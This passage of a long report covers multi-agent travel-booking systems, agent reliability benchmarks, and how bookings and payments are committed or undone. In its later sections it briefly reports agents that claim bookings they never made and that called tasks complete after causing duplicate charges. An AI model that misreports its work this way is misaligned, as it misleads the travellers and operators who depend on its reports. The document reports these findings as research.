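One day after Cognition's post, Anthropic made the opposite case in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes a lead agent that sends out subagents to search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the multi-agent system divided the work and succeeded.

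Single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams used about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from the extra tokens. Anthropic presents this as a reason to use teams, because agents with separate context windows can use more tokens than one agent could.

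Splitting work among subagents makes sense for a search across hundreds of companies, but a comparison of two flights and two hotels fits easily in one context window. Anthropic found that early versions of its system created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so it added rules to prevent this. Under these rules, a search for a simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, and a direct comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each.

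The two companies disagreed less than they seemed to. Anthropic considered teams of agents a poor fit for work where they need the same context or depend heavily on one another. Yan accepted subagents that only answer questions. Both positions allow several agents to read hotel pages at once, but neither supports letting them make related bookings at the same time.

### Evidence from 2026

Most of the academic comparisons published in 2026 still used models from 2025 or earlier, and their results were unfavorable to teams of agents. Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six systems that design their own teams. As a baseline, they had one model answer each question five times and took the most common answer. The baseline usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, where using teams improved the results of GPT-5 and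 Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the automatically designed teams had become a version of the baseline, running the same prompt three times and combining the answers.

A team of agents designed by people did far better. The researchers created a task that involves finding share prices in long tables and working out which of several investors reached a profit target first. In their system, a model turns the question into a structured form, and ordinary code sends each investor's data to separate agents and compares the results. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 96.5% at a similar cost. GPT-4o did not benefit, because it kept making mistakes in retrieval and arithmetic. This is a best case, since the researchers designed the task and the team to suit each other. Still, like the solver in the previous section, it supports using ordinary code for sums and comparisons.

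Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found that teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points below single agents that had the same budget or could answer several times. Teams beat a single agent that answered once in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the lead disappeared when the single agent could answer several times. The audit includes the studies by Kim and colleagues, Tran and Kiela, and Jwalapuram and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm them. In travel, repeated answers can only partly replace a team, because an agent can read a cancellation policy five times and take the majority view but can't do the same with a flight purchase.

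In theory, messages between agents can add information only if the agents have different evidence, as the flight and hotel workers do. But different evidence doesn't guarantee that the messages will help. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi that split the evidence among agents, debate did worse than a control in which the messages had mismatched content, and worse than random guessing among the four answers. The experiment used one open-weight model, and a stronger one might combine the evidence better.

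By April 2026 Cognition was using teams of agents itself. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that a separate reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin proposes, and that 58% of these bugs are severe. The reviewer works best if it starts without the coding agent's context, partly because it then has less text to keep track of. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include the reviewer's false alarm rate. By the formula above, false alarms can cancel out the benefit.

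Cognition also lets a managing agent divide large projects among other agents. The managers tended to assume that the other agents had the same information they did, and those agents did not share discoveries that affected the team unless developers worked to make them. Yan still recommends that only one agent make changes while the others contribute information and advice.

For the Lisbon trip, that would mean separate workers to search for flights and hotels but a single agent to make both bookings. Before that agent paid, a reviewer could compare the checkout pages with the user's request. Unlike Cognition's code reviewer, this reviewer would need the request from the start, because Hotel Y's checkout page wouldn't show that the travellers wanted a refundable room.

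## How often such systems finish a task, and how that is measured

However the agents divide the work, booking a trip takes many steps. Suppose that the Lisbon trip takes 60 clicks, entries and tool calls, that each one succeeds 99% of the time, and that the system never recovers from a failed step. As with the settings in a flight search, the chances multiply, so all 60 steps succeed only 55% of the time:

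```
0.99^60 = 0.55
```

An agent that rarely makes a mistake would therefore fail on 45% of trips.

In practice agents do better than this, because they notice some of their failed steps and try again. If the agent detects a share d of its failures and retries each of those steps once, the chance that a step ends up right is

```
0.99 + 0.01 × d × 0.99
```

When d is 50%, the whole trip succeeds 74% of the time, about the same as if the agent never retried but made half as many mistakes. When d is 90%, it succeeds 94% of the time, so it is worth having software check whether each click had any effect.

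Retrying does not help with an error that looks like a success. If the orchestrator gives the hotel-booking worker dates that are a week too late, the calendar accepts them, the search returns rooms and the booking goes through. No step fails, so nothing triggers a retry, and a retry with the same instruction would use the same wrong dates. The system can catch the error only by comparing the booking with something the error has not affected, such as the user's original message.

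### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent's choices vary from run to run, so researchers often run each task several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. It comes from code generation, where a programmer can test several attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same kind of request right every time.

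If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

```
pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. For example, suppose an agent finds Flight A in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of them leave out the failure, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the runs include a success.

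Two systems with the same average score can differ greatly on these measures.

| Measure | 90% chance of success on every task | Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@4 | 99.99% | 90% |
| Pass^4 | 66% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure outcome consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For each task, they calculate (2p - 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, then average the results across tasks. A task that the agent passes half the time scores 0, and one that it always passes or always fails scores 1.

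For someone who books a single trip, the two systems are equally good. A company that handles thousands of similar trips would probably prefer the consistent one, since it can find out which tasks fail and assign those to people. The inconsistent system has an advantage in searching, because it can search four times and keep the best result, but repeating a payment could charge the customer more than once.

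Real agents fall between these extremes. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), three models each attempted 200 customer-service tasks 50 times. Depending on the model, some attempts succeeded and others failed on 94 to 123 of the tasks. The researchers had first screened the tasks with one of the models, so the share may not be typical. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Their reliability score combines an agent's consistency, its resistance to small changes in conditions, and its ability to predict its own failures.

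### An airline's customer-service desk

τ-bench includes a set of 50 airline tasks in which the agent works for the airline. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has 13 tools for reading and changing a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. It must also follow a written policy. In one task, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles but has a basic economy ticket, which the policy does not allow the agent to change. The policy does allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

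Each task has one correct outcome. A program compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent's messages contain any required figures, such as the amount of a refund. This check is quick and objective, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still pass if it makes the right change without asking the customer to confirm it.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 35% of the airline tasks. Models from 2026 do much better on τ²-bench, a successor that keeps the airline domain. *XYEval* (2026) gives scores for five of these models, both with ordinary customers and with customers who make misleading suggestions.

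| Model | Ordinary customer | Misleading suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 42% |

The differences in the middle column are three tasks at most, but the drop in the last column is large for every model. In the Lisbon case, the traveller might say that Flight B should get them there in time for the reception. An agent that accepts this without checking the landing time would book the wrong flight.

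GPT-5.1 led the airline tasks with 80.0% as of 20 November 2026 on *τ²-Bench*, a leaderboard from OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models. Scores from different groups are hard to compare. One reason may be that the simulated customer is itself a model and can end a conversation early or reveal its hidden instructions. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that one agent's score on the retail tasks rose from 57.0% to 80.7% when only the model playing the customer was changed.

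Another 38 entries on OpenRouter's leaderboard scored at least 75%, at costs ranging from about 1 cent to $1.27 per task. When such different models all score just below the top, some of the remaining failures probably come from the test itself. According to the page *Benchmark* on Princeton University's agent leaderboard, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% without the faulty ones, according to the leaderboard's page on Google models, *Provider*. In March 2026 Sierra, the company that developed τ-bench, released τ³-bench, which includes many corrections to these tasks.

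The grading program can also be too strict or too lenient. In one task it looks for the text "23553", so an agent that correctly reports savings of "$23,552.50" fails. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that the right response to many τ²-bench tasks is to refuse, and an agent can pass some of these tasks by doing nothing.

Even with the faulty tasks removed, agents are not fully consistent. GPT-5.5 scored 79.5% with an outcome consistency of 0.83, according to the leaderboard page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. These figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, in which the model passed 18 or 19 tasks every time, five only sometimes and the rest never. That would make its pass^3, the share of tasks passed in all three runs, about 70%.

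Both measures fall when the agent must first find the relevant policies in a company's knowledge base, as in τ-Knowledge, another Sierra benchmark. In March 2026 the best model tested, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks on one attempt, and its pass^4 was 9.3%. If the model had the same 25.5% chance of passing each task, its pass^4 would have been 0.4%, so it must have passed some tasks much more reliably than others.

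### The same task in a different form

Repeating an identical task reveals only part of an agent's inconsistency, because a traveller's next hotel site will have a different calendar. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing details in questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, within which the details vary but the skill tested and the difficulty stay the same.

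| Model | One try at one question | Four tries at one question, all correct | Four tries at all four questions, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% right on one try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers across a family of four versions of a question had to be correct. Most of the drop comes from changing the question. If Gemini 4 Carbon's results on the four versions were independent, it would get all 16 answers right 77.4% of the time, close to the actual 80.5%. Success on one version is therefore weak evidence that a model will succeed on the next. By analogy, a developer who tests an agent many times on one hotel's site may learn little about how it will do on a similar site.

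Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for complete families from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Browser agents that work from screenshots may therefore be unable to correct a misread calendar by reasoning for longer.

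The models answered each question in one turn and without tools, so the results don't measure how often agents succeed. Failures are probably also more common in these results than in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

### Copies of websites and the live web

The airline tests give agents tools but no web pages. WebArena, the best-known test that uses pages, has 812 tasks on local copies of five kinds of site: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a code-hosting service and a map. A program checks the agent's answer or the final state of the site. Because the researchers control the sites, every agent can start from the same pages, and orders in the shop cost nothing.

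In 2024 Magentic-One completed 32.8% of WebArena's tasks and 14.6% of those that involved more than one site, while people completed 78% of the full set. Fourney and colleagues found that its most common errors were repeating actions that had already failed and finishing without checking the result. The stall counter should stop the repetition, but only if the model detects that the team is stuck. Weak models still repeat failed actions. In an example from OpenRouter, GPT-4o mini tried to split a ticket price across several payment methods, but the amounts didn't add up. It repeated the same rejected call dozens of times until it reached the 200-step limit.

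Surfer 2, with its optional orchestrator, reached 69.6% on WebArena in October 2025. Andreux and colleagues report that it exceeds human performance on all their benchmarks, but only when allowed multiple attempts. That result is closer to pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, than to what a traveller would experience. The researchers also adjusted WebArena's original implementation, so the score is only roughly comparable with Magentic-One's.

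Some researchers use WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks that its creators checked and corrected. Scores on it can't be compared directly with scores on the full WebArena set. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) warns that a good result on one does not confirm a good result on the other, because both use the same sites.

Other benchmarks test agents on live websites. WebVoyager covers 15 popular sites, including Booking.com. Online-Mind2Web has fewer tasks but many more sites. WebRetriever covers 800 sites in many industries and languages, and Han describes it as the basis of the competition mentioned earlier. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tasks that involve several sites.

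| Benchmark | Tasks | Sites | Who or what grades | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | 5 local copies | Program | 69.6% (Surfer 2, October 2025) |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 15 live | Model | 97.1% on 590 tasks (Surfer 2, October 2025) |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 136 live | Model | 83% (Microsoft's single agent with GPT-5.4, 2026) |
| WebRetriever | 1,550 | 800 live | People verify the result | 28% (agent with Kimi K3, 2026) |
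| CAP | 420 | 108 live | Model with a checklist for each task | 8% (Manus, late 2025) |

None of these scores comes from the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so they probably understate what the best agents can now do. Differences between the benchmarks explain more of the range from 8% to 97% than differences between the agents.

An average CAP task involves three websites, seven complicated actions, such as dragging a map, and four details that the agent must read from a chart, an image or a changing page. Xu and colleagues tested eight agents on 198 of these tasks and counted a task as complete only if the agent satisfied every item on the task's checklist. By that standard, Manus completed 8%, and graduate students with an hour for each task completed 10%. The students usually failed because they overlooked one requirement in a long list.

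With partial credit, the agent Comet averaged 48%, compared with 35% for people, although it fully completed only 6% of the tasks. Partial credit compares agents more fairly on such long tasks, but it would be misleading for a trip. A system that found Flight A and a hotel near the venue would get most of the points for the Lisbon request, even if the room was not refundable.

Travel sites were among the hardest. Google Flights had one of the two lowest scores of any site, at 0.048 out of 1. Choosing a range of dates, which almost every hotel search requires, was one of the two hardest actions, at 0.110.

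### Faulty graders and missing websites

Live sites are more realistic than copies, but they change. *RMSWeb* (2026) dropped 55 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because they were outdated or impossible to verify, which left 588. Andreux and colleagues used 590, and Microsoft used 595 for its Fara models. All three report their results as WebVoyager scores, though the tasks differ slightly and the sites may have changed between tests.

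Live tests also need a grader that can handle many different pages, and this is usually a model. For their artificial websites, Pham-Dinh and colleagues compared a model judge and programmed checks with human judgments. On recordings of people doing the tasks, and deliberately incomplete versions of those recordings, the model was right 98.2% of the time and the programmed checks 98.9%. On runs by actual agents, accuracy fell to 92.2% for the model and 88.9% for the programmed checks. Agents fail in messier ways than a recording that stops before the last step, so tests on constructed examples may overstate a grader's accuracy.

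When an agent rarely succeeds, a judge's mistaken approvals can outnumber the real successes, as may have happened with the flight searches in Microsoft's data. Suppose a judge is wrong about 8% of successes and 8% of failures. An agent that completes 5% of its tasks would then appear to complete 12%, because the judge would approve some of its failures. An agent that completes 90% would appear to complete 84%.

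Benchmarks also tend to leave out sites where agents cannot work. Xu and colleagues started with 139 popular sites and removed 31 that blocked automated access or required a login. This makes sense for comparing what agents can do, but the resulting scores can overstate how often an agent would succeed for a traveller, whose airline may block it. An agent that completed 80% of tasks on the sites that admitted it would complete only 62% overall if 22% of sites turned it away, as in CAP's original list.

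### Tests that stop before payment

The benchmarks that come closest to booking a trip all leave out the purchase or simulate it. TravelPlanner scores written plans. Agents in τ-bench make reservations in an invented database. Microsoft's flight tasks end before the agent submits personal data or pays, and CAP excludes tasks that spend real money or require a private account. Buying a plane ticket on every run would be expensive and would take seats from real passengers.

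As a result, none of the scores above is a success rate for real bookings. Even if an agent reaches the checkout page with the right flight, the fare may rise before the agent pays, or the bank may send a security code to the traveller's phone. A field test would have to cover these situations and count it as a failure whenever a site blocked the agent. Researchers could limit the cost by booking refundable rooms like the one at Hotel X. They would also need to confirm each reservation with the hotel, because an agent can report a booking it never made.

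## How bookings are paid for, committed and undone

Suppose the Lisbon system goes on to pay. The user has approved Flight A with Hotel X for $2,040, and a worker buys the two plane tickets. Before it can pay for the hotel, someone else takes the last room at X. No agent made a mistake, but the travellers now have a $1,350 flight and no hotel room, which the user never agreed to.

### Why a trip is not one transaction

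A bank avoids such half-finished results when it moves money between two of its own accounts. Its database treats the withdrawal and the deposit as one atomic transaction, meaning either both take effect or neither does. If the deposit fails, the database undoes the withdrawal.

This works because one database holds both accounts. But the airline has the record of Flight A, the hotel has the record of the room, and neither can change the other's. Even a flight involves several records. *How shopping and paying for travel is changing*, a presentation by Hoyles for the airlines' trade body, lists separate records for the booking, the ticket, the payment and the seat inventory, among others, which the airline has to keep aligned.

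Two-phase commit is a way to make separate databases act together. A coordinator tells each database to prepare its change and lock the records involved. If all of them report that they are ready, the coordinator tells them to go ahead. But a hotel would have to lock its last room while it waited for an instruction from someone else's software, and perhaps for longer if that software crashed. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a design for agents that can undo their work, rejects two-phase commit because of its overhead and the risk of such blocking.

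An orchestrator can't make up for the lack of a shared database. If its ledger lists Hotel X as booked but the hotel has no reservation, the travellers have no room. Nambi Palanivelu, an executive at the technology company Cognizant, says AI can recommend a trip but "the system of record has to commit" (Mills, 2026, *Seeking Value*, in a series presented by Cognizant). Booking everything through one sales channel doesn't help much either. The TripServices platform, which Travelport (2026) launched in June, offers flights and hotel stays through a single connection, but each supplier still has to accept its own booking.

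### Holds, price checks and the order of booking

The simplest protection is a temporary hold, in which the airline or hotel sets aside a seat or room until a deadline. A system that could hold both Flight A and Hotel X would wait until both holds were in place before paying for either. However, many fares can't be held, and a hold may expire while the user is deciding.

Free cancellation can serve the same purpose. In the United States, airlines must generally offer either a 24-hour hold or free cancellation within 24 hours of booking to customers who book directly at least a week before departure. The rule wouldn't help the Lisbon travellers if they were leaving in five days.

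Just before it pays, the worker should also check that the room is still available and check both final prices, including taxes and fees. If the total exceeds $2,040, it should stop and report the change. This check would have caught the problem if the room at X had sold before the worker bought the flight. Prices or availability could still change in the seconds between the check and the payment, so the payment itself also needs a limit.

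The order of booking matters because the two items cost different amounts to undo. Suppose the airline charges $200 per person to cancel Flight A, while Hotel X is free to cancel until Tuesday. If the worker buys the flight first and then can't get the room, cancelling the flight costs $400. If it books the room first and then can't get the flight, cancelling the room costs nothing. The expected loss from cancellation fees is

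```
flight first = P(flight succeeds) × P(hotel fails) × flight's fee
hotel first  = P(hotel succeeds) × P(flight fails) × hotel's fee
```

If each booking has a 5% chance of failing, booking the flight first loses $19 on average, while booking the hotel first loses nothing. A booking can fail even when there are plenty of seats, because the traveler's card may be declined. In a survey cited by Hoyles, a quarter of passengers reported a recent card decline when buying an airline ticket.

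The formula covers only cancellation fees. If Flight A is the only flight that arrives in time and has two seats left, it could sell out while the agent books a room. When there are also many suitable hotels, it may be better to buy the flight first and risk the $400.

### How a retry can book twice

Suppose the worker has booked the room and sends the payment for Flight A, but receives no reply from the airline's server. The request may have failed, or the airline may have issued the tickets and its reply may have been lost. The worker may buy the tickets twice if it tries again, or leave the travellers without a flight if it gives up.

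Payment companies use idempotency keys, which are unique labels for requests, to avoid duplicate charges. The service stores each key it has processed. When it receives the same key again, it returns the original result without charging the card again.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents handle such failures on six simulated services, including one for billing. In the first version of the test, only some of the services accepted keys, while in the second, every action that could cause a duplicate accepted one. The table shows how often agents repeated an action that should have happened once, averaged over four recent models.

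| What happened to the first request | Duplicates, keys accepted by some services | Duplicates, keys accepted everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| It took effect, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| It took effect after the agent stopped waiting | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Strong models handle a lost reply well because they check whether the action took effect before they try again. In a larger test, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of these cases. But checking fails if the first request is still on its way. The worker looks for a booking, finds none and buys the tickets again, and then the original request goes through as well.

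Li proves that an agent that always completes its task can't rule out duplicate bookings, however much it checks, unless it knows how long a request can take. The agent can't tell a lost request from a slow one. It must eventually resend a lost request to complete its task, so it will also resend one that is slow enough, and both may go through.

Waiting before the check helps if delays are short and predictable. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that assumed a maximum of one hour got the right result without duplicates 84% of the time. The average attempt took 50 simulated minutes, and a real fare could easily change in that time. When keys were accepted everywhere, agents got the right result 92% of the time in under a minute.

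Most of the remaining duplicates occurred because the agent left the key out of its first request. In a few cases it created a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. Agents rarely noticed their duplicates, and they reported the task as complete in 90% of the attempts that produced one. The orchestrator should therefore compare the number of bookings and charges with what the user approved, rather than trust the worker's report.

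Ordinary software can create the keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes a key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the current time period, so a retry would get a different key if it fell in the next period or if the model spelled a passenger's name differently. It would be safer for the software to create and save one key when the user approves a purchase, then attach it to every attempt at that purchase.

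A key works only if the service accepts it, and a browser agent usually can't add one to an airline's checkout page. If the page freezes after the worker clicks "Pay", the worker should look for a booking or a confirmation email. If it finds neither, it should ask the user. Li's results support asking. On services that offered no way to check, agents usually asked a human operator and produced duplicates in 13% of cases, compared with 28% to 31% on services where they could check but couldn't use a key.

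### Sagas and cancellation fees

Keys prevent double bookings, but they don't help when the flight succeeds and the hotel fails. The usual remedy is a saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long transaction into steps, each with a compensating step. For the Lisbon trip, cancelling the flight compensates for buying it. If a later step fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

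```
completed = []
for step in [buy Flight A, book Hotel X]:
    create a key and save it in the log with the step
    result = send(step, key)     # no reply: resend with the same key
    if result is "confirmed":
        save the confirmation number
        add step to completed
    else:
        for earlier in reverse(completed):
            run the compensating step for earlier
        tell the user what happened and what it cost
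        stop
```

When the last room at X has gone, the saga runs as follows.

| Step | Result | Money spent so far |
|---|---|---|
| Buy Flight A | Airline issues the tickets | $1,350 |
| Book Hotel X | Hotel has no rooms left | $1,350 |
| Cancel Flight A | Airline refunds $950 | $400 |

The saga has worked as designed, but the travellers have lost $400 and still have to get to Lisbon. An airline processes a cancellation under its fare rules and doesn't restore the earlier state as a database can. The cancellation may also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensating step is a separate operation with its own permissions and failures. If the airline's cancellation service is down, the travellers still have the flight.

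Here it would be better to keep the flight and look for another hotel. The user had raised the budget to $2,100, which leaves $750 for a refundable room. Even a $900 room would exceed the budget by only $150, less than the cancellation fee. But the user approved Hotel X, so the system has to ask before it books a different one.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that the user should make this kind of decision. In their example, an agent pays a deposit to reserve an apartment, and the letting agency's agent then demands excessive personal data. Security software stops the application, and the user loses the deposit without a chance to negotiate. No compensating step can recover the money, so Bhatia and Neuman want the system to present the choice before it stops. They recommend a short summary of what the system has completed, what it has undone,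 what is pending and what is irreversible. For the Lisbon trip, the summary would show that the airline has issued the tickets, Hotel X is full and cancelling the flight costs $400, and it would list any other refundable rooms.

They also propose attaching the compensating step to the permission to make a purchase. An agent at another company may never see the user's plan, but it would receive instructions for undoing a purchase along with the authority to make it. They warn that easy recovery could tempt developers to check purchases less carefully beforehand, though they have not tested this hypothesis.

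### Tests with language-model agents

Few agent systems can undo what they have done. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

SagaLLM was an early attempt to use sagas with language models. Chang and Geng illustrate it with a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne that requires two flights, two hotels and a train. Language models plan the trip with the user, and the system then makes the five bookings as a saga. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones, revises the affected part of the plan and asks the user to approve the change.

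Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, none of which involved bookings. In one, Pat had reached the airport at 12:40 pm to collect two guests when an accident at 1 pm tripled travel times. DeepSeek R1 wrote a new plan in which Pat left for the airport after 1 pm, even though Pat had already driven there. A booking agent with the same fault might make a new plan that ignores the fact that it has already bought Flight A. SagaLLM guards against this by recording completed actions in a log that later planning can't change. Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, although they describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible. They give no success rates, so the tests provide little evidence of how reliably SagaLLM would recover.

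*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes over more of the recovery from the language model and logs every tool call an agent makes. When a call fails, the software retries it if the error looks temporary, then prompts a model to find an alternative. If that fails too, the software works through the log in reverse, calls the tool that undoes each completed action and reports its actions to the agent. Developers can specify which tool undoes which, for example by pairing `book_flight` with `cancel_flight`, or let a model work it out.

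On the airline tasks in τ²-bench, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 82% for an ordinary agent. Declining a task also counted as success if the system left nothing half-done. RAC completed 81% of the tasks in full.

In a harder test, which resembled the Lisbon problem, the agent had to book separate flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the right response was to cancel the first two. Perera and colleagues ran each system three times with each of two models.

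| System | Clean recoveries, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Clean recoveries, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ordinary agent told how to recover | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it. Still, the stronger model did not solve the problem. RAC also averaged 15 compensating calls per run with the weaker model, although only two flights needed cancelling. In a scheduling test without limits on tokens or rounds of planning, SagaLLM made 34,000 unnecessary compensating calls. A real airline could charge a fee each time a system booked and cancelled a flight.

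RAC also treats an action as having no lasting effect if it finds no tool to undo it. This is wrong for a ticket that nobody can cancel. A booking system should take a missing compensating step as a sign that the purchase is final, and either leave that purchase until last or ask the user before making it.

The recovery software can also crash halfway through a booking. *Janus* (2026) writes each step to a log before carrying it out, so a restarted system can continue from the same point. It cancels a step only after cancelling any steps that depend on it. If the Lisbon travellers had booked an airport transfer to meet Flight A, for example, Janus would cancel the transfer before the flight.

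### Paying without seeing the card number

An agent that types a card number into a checkout page has the number in its context window, so it could end up in a log or on a fraudulent site. Giving the agent a payment token instead avoids this. The token replaces the card number and works only under certain conditions, such as with one merchant or up to a certain amount.

The user gives their card details to a bank, card network or secure storage service (a vault). The agent receives only a token or a reference to the card. When the agent starts a payment, the vault or card network matches the token to the real card, checks any restrictions and asks the user's bank to authorise the charge. The one-time card numbers available to Meta's Muse offer similar protection.

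When a trip involves several merchants, the spending limit has to account for all of them. If the Lisbon agent could spend up to $2,040 with each of two merchants, it could spend $4,080 in total. The system could instead use one token for $1,350 that works only with the airline and another for $690 that works only with the hotel. A shared limit would also work, but somebody would have to keep track of both payments.

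A token's limits restrict what the agent can spend, but they don't necessarily prove what the user agreed to. To provide that proof, some systems add a mandate, a signed record of what the user has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. The user's device signs the mandate with a secret key, and others can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it.

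### What the payment protocols check

The main payment companies and AI developers have published several schemes for purchases by agents. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. OpenAI and Stripe, a payment company, released the Agentic Commerce Protocol the same month, and Visa followed with its Trusted Agent Protocol in October. Mastercard already had Agent Pay, a programme that gives agents tokens, and planned to offer it to all its US cardholders by the end of 2025. In March 2026 it added Verifiable Intent, a standard for recording the user's approval that it developed with Google (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*).

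The table describes the three 2025 protocols as first published, along with Verifiable Intent.

| Scheme | Signed record | Signer | Check at payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | The user's conditions, or an exact basket and price | User; the merchant also signs the basket | Does the purchase fit the signed mandate? |
| OpenAI and Stripe | No signed mandate; the user confirms on screen | None | Does the token cover this seller, amount and time? |
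| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's requests to the merchant's website | Agent | Did a recognised agent send this request to this site? |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The user's approval, with the amount, merchant and time window | User | Does the payment match the approval? |

Unlike the others, Visa's protocol helps a merchant tell an approved agent from an unknown program. The online travel company eDreams ODIGEO uses it, along with Visa's directory of agents, to recognise verified agents that make bookings. The protocol's signature identifies the agent but doesn't prove that the user wants Hotel X, so a merchant might combine it with a mandate or a restricted token.

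Mandates are weaker when the user's conditions are hard to express as limits. Suppose the user authorises up to $690 at a booking site that sells both hotels. A payment of $540 for Hotel Y would satisfy the limits on amount, merchant and time, even though the room is non-refundable. Bhatia and Neuman consider the name "Verifiable Intent" misleading for this reason. The standard can carry the user's instructions in ordinary language, but cryptography can't establish whether a purchase fulfils them. A mandate for an exact basket would exclude Hotel Y if the basket names the hotel or states the cancellation terms.

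None of these checks makes the trip atomic, meaning that either every booking succeeds or none does. Google's announcement of AP2 included the example of an agent making signed bookings for a flight and a hotel at the same time, within a single budget. This would leave less time for the room to sell to someone else, but the hotel could still refuse the booking after the airline had accepted. The travellers would then have a valid, fully authorised payment for Flight A but no room. A valid signature also does not settle who is legally responsible for paying for a wrong purchase.

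### The flight purchase of 12 November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Travelport, Booked AI, Basis Theory and Mastercard announced that an AI agent had searched for, booked and paid for a real flight. According to *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), in the trade publication FinWave Japan, the purchase went roughly as follows.

1. Booked AI's travel agent used Travelport's TripServices to retrieve live offers from a major airline. The offers used the airline standard NDC.
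2. The user reviewed the flight and fare in a chat and approved the specific booking and price.
3. Verifiable Intent linked this approval to the transaction, so that the payment could be checked against it.
4. The agent started the payment through Agent Pay, using a token. The card details stayed in Basis Theory's vault, and the agent never saw the card number.
5. After the payment was authorised, Travelport and the airline's own systems completed the booking and issued the ticket.

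The payment could go ahead only if the transaction matched the approval. Any later purchase would have needed new approval from the cardholder. The airline remained the merchant throughout, with no other company's checkout in between, so it kept control of the sale.

The purchase was a demonstration, and the companies did not disclose the airline, the flight number, the price or a date for a commercial launch. Consumers could already book flights by chat through a service that Mindtrip (2026) had launched in May with PayPal and the travel technology company Sabre. The November purchase is more notable for linking the user's approval to the payment.

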